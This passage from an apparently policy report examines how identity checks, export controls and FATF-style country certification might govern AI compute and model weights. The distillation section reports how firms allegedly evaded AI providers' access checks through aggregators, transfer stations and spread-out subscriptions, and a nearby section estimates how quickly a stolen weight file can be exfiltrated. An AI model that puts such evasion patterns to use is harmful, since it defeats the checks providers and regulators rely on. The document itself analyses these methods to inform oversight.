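A data center that learns the Istanbul company's name could undercut the reseller by offering the company a lower price next time. A rule could ban such use, as the EU's travel rule does for payment data, but the reseller might never find out why it lost the customer. It would be safer for an independent body to hold the names, check them, and tell the data center only whether it may proceed. This resembles the central store that FATF has asked about for payments, and it would be an attractive target for spies and thieves.

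Developers, by contrast, worry that a rival who learns that a company has just rented 20,000 chips can guess that a new model is coming. Egan and Heim would limit the disclosure to facts the provider needs anyway, such as the number of chips and how they are connected. The check would not require access to the customer's code or data, so it would work even with "confidential" computing services. But under a travel rule more companies would learn the size of the order, so the purpose field should give only a broad category.

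Privacy also limits what providers can do about split orders, because they would have to compare customers to find a developer with accounts at four data centers. American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim note that the authorities have accepted well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats, and they recommend official guidance for compute.

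They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Two data centers could use it to discover that both serve the Istanbul company. The method fails if the developer uses a different shell company at each site, unless the lists also include verified owners.

Receiving names can also create legal risk. A data center that learns its reseller serves a Shenzhen company has the "knowledge" that triggers the license duty. Morrison Foerster notes that under the remote-access rule, knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain also removes an exemption for foreign-made products that contain American chips. Some suppliers might prefer not to receive the data. American law already counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove that a company avoided asking. If the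 message were compulsory, an investigator would only need to show that it arrived or that the data center started the service without it.

The industry's other major objection is that customers will leave. The Semiconductor Industry Association's comments on the AI Diffusion Rule (SIA, 2025) said BIS had drafted the rule without formal consultation, calibrated it poorly and put American leadership at risk. They also rejected the government's claim that the rule would leave most AI technology unaffected. The rule would have required licenses worldwide, so the objection applies less strongly to a duty to send names. Still, a customer with nothing to hide may choose a provider that asks fewer questions and delivers sooner.

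Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services, partly because it would reduce American companies' market share and encourage China to build its own services. They also warned that if only the United States imposed identity checks, customers who valued privacy would move to places with lighter rules.

Data centers that use American chips already bear much of this burden under the remote-access rule, though, and each has to devise its own questions. A standard message would let the reseller in Singapore answer once and send the same file to every data center it uses. Honest companies might then spend less than they do now, and a customer that one data center had questioned closely would gain less by trying another.

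## Could identity data travel with model weights?

From January 2025 to November 2026, US export law had a category for model weights, numbered 4E091. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and appeared on the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods, software and technology that may need an export license. It appears to be the only legal attempt to control transfers of weights in general, and no company ever had to comply with it.

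### What category 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to any country. A closed model is one whose weights the developer has not published. BIS used the number of operations as a rough proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was roughly double the number of operations used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the requirement did not apply to any existing model.

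Many ordinary transfers would have needed no license. Developers could have sent weights to companies in 18 allied countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, if the recipient's ultimate parent was also from an allied country or the United States. Companies from these countries could have kept weights almost anywhere else, except in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS would have refused applications for all other recipients by default. A California developer could therefore have put a model in its own data center in India, but would probably not have got permission to supply the same file to an Indian bank.

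The rule exempted every model whose developer had published the weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to divert a closed model when a better one was free to download. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a stronger model.

BIS required less identity data about weights than about chips. Before sending chips under the exception for allies, an exporter had to obtain a signed certificate in which the recipient gave its name and promised not to pass the chips on to certain users. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, did not require this certificate for weights.

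For weights stored outside the allied countries, the exception required the operator to keep them on devices that no other organization used and to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. Any connection still fast enough for someone to extract the whole file within six months could offer only a few defined functions, such as answering users' questions. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires a speed of about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

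Companies were supposed to start complying on May 15, 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule. As Morrison Foerster notes, the remote-access rule removed 4E091 from the list in November 2026. Officials therefore never learned how companies would have complied. A narrower condition remains in the January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, but it covers only models trained on those chips.

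### Why copying a file is unlike making a payment

When the bank in Lyon sends 1,500 dollars to Dakar, it reduces the sender's balance, and the bank in Dakar increases the cousin's. If either bank failed to record its side, its books would not balance and an accountant would eventually notice. Banks kept these records long before governments took an interest in money laundering, so FATF only had to add names to them.

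A developer who sends model weights to a partner keeps its own copy, so no accounting check forces anyone to record the transfer. The transfer also leaves no public entry, and both parties can go on copying the file. Crypto-assets are closer to money, because the sender can no longer spend what it has sent. Even a transfer between two self-hosted wallets appears on the blockchain.

This also limits what an investigator can learn from a record. If the cousin in Dakar passes the 1,500 dollars on, the cousin no longer has the money, and an investigator can follow the payments to find out who does. But if a developer sends a model to five companies and each of them sends it to five more, there are 31 copies, including the developer's own, and a record of the developer's transfers accounts for only six of them.

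A mistaken transfer of weights is also harder to undo than a mistaken payment. A bank can return money and show that it has done so. A company that receives weights by mistake can delete the file and say it kept no copy, but the developer has no reliable way to check.

### Can anyone see weights cross a border?

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers learned in training), each stored in one byte. Its weights would fill a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. The table shows how long the file would take to transfer over different connections at full speed.

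| Connection speed | Time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2 hours and 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
| 0.5 megabits per second | About six months |

A 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry 108 terabytes a day, and the file would use less than 1 percent of that. The sender can halve the file's size by storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A traveler can also carry the file across a border on a pocket-sized drive.

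The telecom company that carries the data can see the network addresses at each end and the amount of traffic between them. If the sender has encrypted the file, the company can't tell whether a terabyte going from California to Singapore is a model, a backup of customer records or a film archive. The sender can also break the file into a thousand pieces and send them over several weeks. To make carriers look for weights, a government would have to weaken the encryption that also protects bank accounts and medical records.

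That leaves the companies at each end of a transfer and whoever hosts their machines. BIS had given cloud providers a role like an intermediary's. According to AGORA's text of the BIS rule, a provider that helped train a model covered by 4E091 for a company from outside the allied countries was to treat this as a warning sign, ask whether the customer intended to export the weights, and then either apply for a license or tell the customer to do so. If the customer exported the weights without a license, the provider might have aided a violation.

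A cloud provider is well placed to ask, because it knows how much compute the customer has used. But it may not be able to control what the customer does with the model afterward. The speech-recognition company that rented 1,000 chips in Johor will want to take its finished model home to Istanbul, and can download it like any other file. That model, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would also have been far below the threshold for 4E091.

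The threshold is difficult for anyone but the developer to apply. A bank can read the amount in a payment message, but a file of weights doesn't show how many operations went into training the model. A host would have to rely on the developer's word or estimate the number from the model's size and performance. The threshold does have an advantage over FATF's, because it depends on how the developer trained the model, so sending the file in pieces doesn't bring the model below it.

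Checking identities and imposing penalties are fairly easy when a transfer is authorized. A company that licenses an unpublished model has to negotiate with the developer, and both have offices, bank accounts and chip suppliers that a regulator can reach.

An unknown person with a stolen copy is harder to reach but still needs chips to run the model. However, running a single copy takes little hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. At two dollars an hour per chip, the two servers cost about 23,000 dollars a month. Their combined capacity is about 253,000 TPP, or 2 percent of the threshold in the remote-access rule, so a compute rule designed for large customers would not cover them.

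### Four ways for weights to change hands

How much identity data anyone could collect depends on why the weights are moving. The table compares four kinds of transfer.

| Transfer | Sender | Receiver | Host | What someone could record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement in a foreign data center | The developer | The developer itself or a partner | The data center's operator | Everyone involved |
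| Licensed sale | The developer | The customer | The customer or its cloud provider | The customer, but not people who receive later copies |
| Open publication | The publisher | Anyone | A download site | The publisher and perhaps the first downloaders |
| Theft | An intruder or insider | The thief or a buyer | Often unaware of the contents | Usually nothing at the time |

Developers place weights abroad mainly to serve customers there. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted in 2025 that American developers might need to store models in other countries to serve foreign customers well. If the developer owns the foreign data center, it is both sender and receiver, so it has nobody to send identity data to. It needs an inventory of its own copies, which is simpler than a travel rule.

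If a partner runs the data center, the transfer looks much more like a bank payment. Suppose a California developer wants a partner in Sweden to host its model. The developer could first send a message identifying the model, both companies and the building where the partner will keep the weights. The message could also state whether the partner may make further copies. Once the partner confirmed the details, the developer would send the file. Each company can verify the other's identity from their contract, and each would lose a valuable business relationship by lying.

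A customer may instead want the weights on its own machines, as a hospital might to keep patients' records in the building. Such sales were probably rare among the most advanced models in 2025, since BIS found that developers kept those weights closely held. Because the developer can check the customer as thoroughly as it likes before delivery, a KYC check is enough, as with a direct rental of compute.

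The trouble starts after delivery, when customers can copy the weights. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral spread online after an employee of an early customer leaked a copy. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged the leak and said that the copy carried a watermark. Mistral knew who its customer was, but that did not prevent the leak. A rule could require customers to report every further copy they make, but an employee who makes one in breach of the customer's contract won't report it.

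Openly published weights have a named sender but no particular recipient. A download site could ask users to identify themselves. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them without applying. A rule requiring download sites to identify users would have the same weakness, and the sites would also have to collect the names of many students, hobbyists and companies with lawful purposes.

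BIS chose not to restrict the publication of model weights in 2025. It judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, and gave the example of small companies that had built leading translation services on open-weight models. Independent researchers could also study the models' dangers and work on defenses. If a government decided a model was too dangerous to publish, it would have to stop the publisher beforehand, because a list of downloaders would not enable it to recover the weights.

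Thieves don't supply identity data, and an insider may already be on the list of approved people. Google, for example, already knew the identity of the former engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, a case that Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers.

A single theft of model weights could do lasting damage. BIS warned that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights might permanently gain all the model's abilities, and that anyone holding the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. Limiting the speed of outgoing data probably offers more protection than attaching identity data. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second line could copy the weights out in 13 minutes, leaving security staff almost no time to respond, whereas a limit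 of 63 kilobytes a second would stretch the transfer to six months.

### Copying the abilities without the file

A competitor can also reproduce much of what a model does without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies commonly do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

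In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described a more hostile use. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models in breach of the developers' terms of use. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

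This takes far less data than copying the weights. A billion tokens of English text come to about four gigabytes, or 0.4 percent of the size of a one-terabyte model. They cross the border over months as answers to questions, mixed in with answers to other customers. At an assumed price of ten dollars per million tokens, they would cost 10,000 dollars.

Category 4E091 would not have applied to remote access to models, which BIS deliberately left unrestricted. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* sets out the older distinction in export law that this fits, between downloading software and using it remotely. An American developer is therefore exporting its weights if it lets someone in Shanghai download them, but generally not if it only answers questions sent from there, however many it answers.

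Distillation gives a competitor less than the weights would. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that foreign companies could not use it to reproduce the full abilities of American models but could make similar ones to sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also said that they could deliberately remove the original's safety protections. But even a partial copy can save a lot of money. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training figure excludes the cost of data it obtained through distillation.

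A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. Others have also reported the practice. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024, and Google has documented similar attempts against its Gemini models.

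Identity data might be more useful against distillation than against the theft of weights, because a company selling access can refuse a customer. The six companies evidently expected such checks. According to the advisory, they sent some requests through aggregators, which resell access to many developers' models and automatically hide details about the user. They also used a gray market of "transfer stations", which pass on requests from places where the American developers don't offer service. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

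An aggregator that hides its users resembles an intermediary bank that deletes the payer's name from a payment message. FATF requires intermediary banks to pass on all the identifying information they receive, and legislators could require the same of aggregators and of cloud companies that resell access. Legitimate resellers would probably comply, but the transfer stations would not, because their customers pay to stay hidden. A Chinese developer could also use subscriptions in other people's names. NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies have already bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and spread their requests over several providers so that none would see the whole pattern.

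Without reliable names, providers have to judge customers by their behavior. The agencies suggest that providers secretly make subtle changes to the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer who is wrongly suspected would get worse answers and never know. Better identity data could prevent some of these mistakes, for instance by showing that a customer who asks an unusual number of questions is a university.

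### Would a register of authorized copies be worth having?

There seems to be no published proposal for a travel rule for model weights. The closest equivalents are the US export control 4E091, which dealt mainly with permission and security, and the customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed for compute.

A workable rule for model weights would have to be narrow. It could cover authorized transfers of unpublished weights between separate companies, for models trained with more than, say, 10²⁶ operations, and require developers to keep an inventory of the copies they hold abroad. For each transfer, the developer would record the model, the receiving company and its beneficial owners, the site, the date and any right to make further copies. The record could also include a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which the receiving company could use to confirm that it had the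 right file. The hash would not help anyone identify an altered copy as the same model, because changing a single parameter changes the code.

Suppose a developer keeps a model at six of its own foreign sites, and two partners each keep it at two more. If engineers find a flaw in the software that protects the weights, the developer can immediately warn all ten sites. If a company from a restricted country buys one of the partners, officials can find out which models that partner holds. The developer probably has most of this information already, but it may be scattered among contracts and engineers' notes, and the government may have none of it.

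The register could also help investigators trace a leak. If the model appears on a file-sharing network, they have ten foreign sites to examine. If the developer had made tiny changes to the parameters in each copy, investigators could tell which site the leaked file came from. A careful thief might remove these marks by training the model further or by comparing two copies. If the law made every unrecorded copy a violation, investigators who found one in a data center would not have to prove how it got there.

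The paperwork would cost little compared with the computation. At the prices and efficiency assumed earlier, performing 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours and costs about 140 million dollars. If a file on each partner costs 5,000 dollars, as in the compute example, the developer would pay 10,000 dollars to document both partners.

The main objection is that this burden falls only on companies that comply, and these companies already have the strongest commercial reasons to guard their weights and choose partners carefully. Thieves and disloyal employees would file nothing, and the register would not cover open-weight models or distillation.

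The register could create a new danger, since a thief who obtained it would learn where every copy is and who runs each building. Each company could instead hold its own records until officials ask for them, as banks do under the travel rule. That would remove the central target but slow investigations that involve several countries.

Tracing a leak also achieves less than tracing a payment. A court can freeze stolen money once investigators find it, then return it to the owner. If investigators find out which site leaked a model, they can prosecute the person responsible and repair the fault, but the copies stay in circulation. A register would still be worth its small cost as an inventory, but the storage and speed limits in 4E091 would probably have been more useful against theft.

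## Who would make countries comply?

If Malaysian law doesn't require a data center in Johor to identify its resellers' customers, a foreign government that wants those names can either put pressure on the company directly, as the United States does through its control of chips, or get Malaysia to require it. FATF has spent more than three decades getting governments to pass financial rules. It has no treaty behind it and can't fine anyone, so it relies on evaluations, public lists and the caution of banks.

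### How a country gets onto the grey list

FATF's members grade one another. A team of experts, mostly officials from other countries, studies a country's laws and then visits to question its regulators, police and banks. FATF sent evaluators to the United States in March 2026, for example (FATF, 2026). The team grades the country on each of the 40 Recommendations, to show whether it has the right laws, and on each of 11 outcomes, to show how well its system works in practice. A country without a travel rule would get a poor grade on Recommendation 16. FATF's members then discuss the report at a plenary meeting and settle the grades by consensus. The country's government can argue for better grades at that meeting.

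If a country's grades are bad enough, FATF gives its government time to improve and then agrees an action plan with it. The country goes on the grey list, FATF's public list of countries under increased monitoring, and stays there until it has carried out the plan. Monaco joined the list in June 2024. By October 2026 FATF had found Monaco's plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), and it took the country off the list at the end of that month.

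Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo left the grey list the same day (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026), which left 18 countries on it, according to the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞. In June, FATF had added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia (ANI, *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List*, 2026). Vietnam is still on the list, and FATF has put it on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

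A second list, often called the black list, names Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings, against Iran and North Korea. For Myanmar it asks only for closer checks, and it has warned against disrupting humanitarian aid.

The grey list doesn't forbid any payment, so if it works, it works through how its readers respond. After the October meeting, FinCEN told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position on the listed countries when they review their own policies. A bank may then ask for more paperwork when a customer pays a Vietnamese supplier, or drop a Vietnamese bank whose business earns too little to justify the checks. Vietnamese companies that find it harder to get paid have a reason to complain to their own government.

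The threat of economic harm from greylisting can encourage compliance before any harm occurs. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes businesses and civil society groups that used this threat to press governments to comply. Governments have also used it to overcome domestic opposition to new laws.

### What does listing cost a country?

Listed countries tend to be poor and badly governed, so investors may be leaving them anyway. Researchers have to separate the effect of being listed from the effect of the problems that led to it.

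*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when countries were gray-listed, which is a very large effect. It used a machine-learning method called the double lasso, which selects from a large set of variables those that help predict either inflows or listing, then estimates the effect of listing while holding them constant. This makes it harder for researchers to pick the controls that give the answer they want. However, the method can only adjust for measured variables. If investors left because of a scandal that also alarmed FATF, the estimate may wrongly attribute their departure to the listing.

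*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui Lira, 2026), a newer study from the Inter-American Development Bank, compares flows just before and just after FATF announced a listing, since little else about a country is likely to change in so short a time. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After leaving the list, countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of what they had lost, perhaps because foreign banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed. The estimated drop may be too low, since banks can anticipate a bad evaluation and may act before the announcement.

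Collin and colleagues found that the fall in incoming payments in SWIFT data was more likely for payments from other countries with weak controls. That would be odd if caution at strict Western banks were the cause. Some of the missing payments may have been money that criminals rerouted to avoid scrutiny, in which case the list was doing some good. The study found little evidence that trade suffered.

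Other researchers doubt that markets punish listed countries at all. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reran earlier analyses in which listing had affected cross-border bank liabilities (what banks owe to parties in other countries). The effect disappeared when they added more complete data.

Complying may also bring rewards. FATF evaluates countries in different years, so some had to tighten their rules earlier than others. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) used this difference in timing in *No Country for Dirty Money?* and found that foreign direct investment rose by 8 percent when countries tightened their rules. Trade between countries fell by 4 percent on average, but by much less if their new rules resembled those of their trading partners.

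These studies measure different things, so they contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Listing probably reduces the money coming into a country, but nobody has established by how much. Even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right about the markets, a finance minister who believes listing does damage will still try to avoid it.

A list for compute would need its own means of enforcement. Banks check FATF's list because regulators can fine them for ignoring a risk. A chip supplier would check a list of countries with lax data centers only if it faced a similar penalty or its government blocked its shipments.

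### Certifying countries for AI

The most developed plan for a FATF-like body for AI relies on governments blocking goods at their borders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than inspect companies or individual models. It would judge whether a government's AI rules met international standards and whether the government enforced them.

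The plan's idea of judging governments comes from FATF and from the UN bodies that oversee aviation and shipping. Countries without a certificate would lose valuable trade. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, describes two ways to restrict that trade. Members would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and they could also ban exports of specialized chips and other AI inputs to them.

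Countries could be required to enforce both bans to keep their own certificates. Japan, for example, would risk losing its certificate if it kept selling chips to an uncertified country. This is meant to prevent a common problem with sanctions, where some countries take over the trade that others give up. FATF's Recommendations include a milder requirement that countries apply stricter checks to business with a listed country when FATF asks for them.

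A few major countries could start the organization without waiting for the rest. If the founders included the countries that design and make most advanced AI chips, a government elsewhere that wanted a large data center would have a strong reason to apply to join. The founders could make a compute travel rule one of the standards, and evaluators could visit data centers to check whether resellers were passing on their customers' names.

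The export ban looks much easier to enforce than the import ban. Few companies make advanced chips, and they know roughly where their products go first. But a customs officer can't tell by looking at a phone or a car whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design it, or whether its software contains such a model. Importers would have to declare the AI in their supply chains, and most would rely on what their suppliers told them.

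The plan also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. This exclusion makes the plan easier for governments to accept, but the same chips can run both military and commercial AI, so a government could keep evaluators out of a data center by calling it military.

In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model*, published by the Responsible AI Institute, Shankar suggested a looser use of FATF, as a model for the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 countries launched that process in May 2023, and it has produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

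Shankar mainly argues that a small group of countries can expand. The G7 founded FATF too, and its members now include China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. National AI safety institutes could work together as financial intelligence units do, and regional bodies could adapt the standards to local conditions. But Shankar doubts that the grey list would be easy to adapt to AI. Cutting off a risky country's access to advanced AI or cloud computing would first require the G7 countries to agree on much more of their AI policy than they do now.

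### Would China and Malaysia take part?

FATF's members disagree about much, but nearly all of them want to catch money launderers. China, a member since 2007, has its own reasons to trace money that corrupt officials send abroad, and it can ask other members for help. FATF does have political limits, and its members suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. Still, Chinese and American officials can sit on the same committee and want payment messages to contain the same fields.

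American compute rules, by contrast, exist largely to let the US government decide whether Chinese companies can use advanced chips. China therefore has an incentive to help its companies get around such a system rather than help run it. If a Chinese regulator received a list of end users from Johor, it might warn those users.

The United States and China might agree on a narrower standard. Neither wants a terrorist group to rent enough compute to design a weapon, and both could ask data centers to identify large customers for that reason. The message could include the same fields as an American rule would require. Agreement would depend on what governments were allowed to do with the names, and China would probably want a promise that nobody would use them to deny service to its companies. To make that promise, the United States would have to give up its main current use for the names.

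The countries in between have mixed interests. Four of the five countries that the remote-access rule singles out for extra licensing, all except Thailand, belong to FATF and already accept visits from foreign evaluators. Malaysia was among the first countries to go through the current round of evaluations, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER*. But a Malaysian data center earns the same rent from a Chinese customer as from any other, so if Malaysia imposed strict checks, it would lose business for the sake of other countries' security.

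The US Bureau of Industry and Security has therefore threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule, saying it will monitor them and consider a range of consequences. The table compares these consequences with FATF's lists.

| | FATF's lists | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FATF's members, by consensus | The US government |
| Grounds | Poor grades against published standards | Tolerating evasion, which the rule's summary does not define |
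| Warning | An evaluation, then time to improve | No set procedure in the summary |
| Consequences for the country | Closer checks by foreign banks; countermeasures in the worst cases | Import restrictions, new chip licenses, lower status under US export controls |
| Consequences for companies and people | Costlier and slower payments | A place on the Entity List, or a temporary ban on receiving US exports |
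| Way out | Completing an agreed action plan | None described in the summary |

The American threat to cut off advanced chips is much stronger in the short run than the threat of grey-listing. A country that loses access to the chips can't build the data centers it has planned, whereas a grey-listed country can still receive payments with some extra trouble. The United States can also act without persuading 37 other countries.

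A government that receives a FATF action plan knows what it has to do and can see that its neighbors got similar treatment. A government that fears American penalties can only guess what would satisfy the United States, and it may suspect that the answer depends on trade talks or on who is president. It might arrest a few smugglers and publicize the arrests, but it would have less reason to build a permanent system of customer checks, which the next American administration might not care about.

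### When the United States falls short

The United States has pushed other countries to identify companies' real owners. Its own record on this shows what FATF can do about a powerful member.

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 over President Trump's veto. The law required companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them, and reporting began on 1 January 2024. That year FATF raised the American grade on company ownership from non-compliant, the lowest, to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). JD Supra reports that the law was part of the reason.

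In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners, and on 11 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they need not name any owner who is a US person. FinCEN had by then received about 15 million reports from American companies. It plans to delete the information about US persons and has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the reports from exempt companies.

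FinCEN's reasons were privacy, information security and public trust, and many commenters on the exemption had asked for deletion. But the GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, had urged the Treasury in May to deal with the gaps the exemption left. Banks also lost a database they had hoped to use in their own customer checks, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*.

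FATF published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. Pycraft (2026) quotes the report at length in the commentary *FATF US evaluation 2026* and says the country got one of the top two grades on nine of the 11 outcomes. FATF called the system "mature and highly capable" and praised its financial intelligence, law enforcement and sanctions work.

The two other outcomes got the lowest grade. Supervision outside the financial sector got it because lawyers, accountants and real estate agents still don't have full anti-laundering duties. Company ownership also got it, as it had in 2016. FATF estimated that about 11,667 foreign companies a year would have to report, while the original rule was to cover 32 million companies. It said the United States had not shown that such a narrow rule matched the risks. The grade for the law itself, which FATF had raised two years earlier, fell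 to partially compliant.

FATF has asked the United States to end the exemption for US persons and gave it three years to complete a list of reforms. It also placed the country in enhanced follow-up, which means more frequent progress reports. The United States may have avoided the grey list on the ordinary criteria, since FATF reserves that list for countries with poor grades across much of the system. In any case, FATF has little else to threaten the United States with, because very few foreign banks could stop dealing in dollars, though they could stop dealing with a country like Monaco if they had to.

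When the Treasury announced in November that FATF had adopted the report, its headline was that FATF recognized the effectiveness of the American system.

The exemption also weakens American compute controls. Suppose somebody in Shenzhen sets up a company in Delaware and uses it to order chips for a data center in Singapore. Under the remote-access rule, the supplier should look for the owner, but FinCEN will have no report on the Delaware company for officials to check the supplier's answer against. Any certifying body for AI would face a harder version of the same problem. It could punish most countries by withholding chips, but this would be a weak threat against the United States, because American companies design most of the chips.

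### Standards set by a few

FATF's 38 member countries write standards for more than 200 jurisdictions, and South Africa is the only African member. According to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, 12 of the countries on FATF's lists in mid-2025 were African, and only Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands were in the Global North. Bulgaria and Monaco have since left the lists.

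The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, criticizes FATF for having reviewed countries as if they were all equally responsible for laundering risks. A small country may handle a tiny fraction of the world's criminal money and still need the same laws, reports and trained staff as a financial center. If it falls short, its families and importers face slower payments. Collin and colleagues note that listed countries are poorer on average.

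FATF's defenders can reply that most of these countries take part through its nine regional partner bodies, which carry out their own evaluations. Each country writes its own laws, and FATF has changed its approach under pressure. In 2000 it began a harsher blacklist of countries outside its membership, which gave those countries little chance to negotiate. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund refused to cooperate with FATF while it used this process, and FATF stopped adding names within a few years. In October 2024 it changed its criteria again to focus on three groups: FATF members, rich countries, and countries with large financial sectors. It will now usually leave out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk.

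This reply is fairly good on procedure, but the members still decide what the standards say. Compute would be more lopsided than banking, because nearly every country has banks and some experience of supervising them, while only a handful design advanced chips or train the largest models. A government in West Africa might have to write rules for data centers before it could buy the chips for its first one. The founders could soften this by promising chips or cheap computing time to countries that comply. Trager and colleagues say they want their organization to spread the benefits of AI as well as contain the risks.

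### What governments have promised so far

Governments have not agreed on anything this demanding for AI. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so an evaluator would have very little to grade them on. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

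Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A framework that included the United States and China would have the members that the Paris Call lacks, but both would have to accept outside judgment of their companies.

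FATF also began with little power. The G7 set it up for a single year, and its first recommendations, in 1990, were vague and voluntary. Members first filled in questionnaires about themselves and later visited one another. FATF didn't publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000, eleven years after it was founded.
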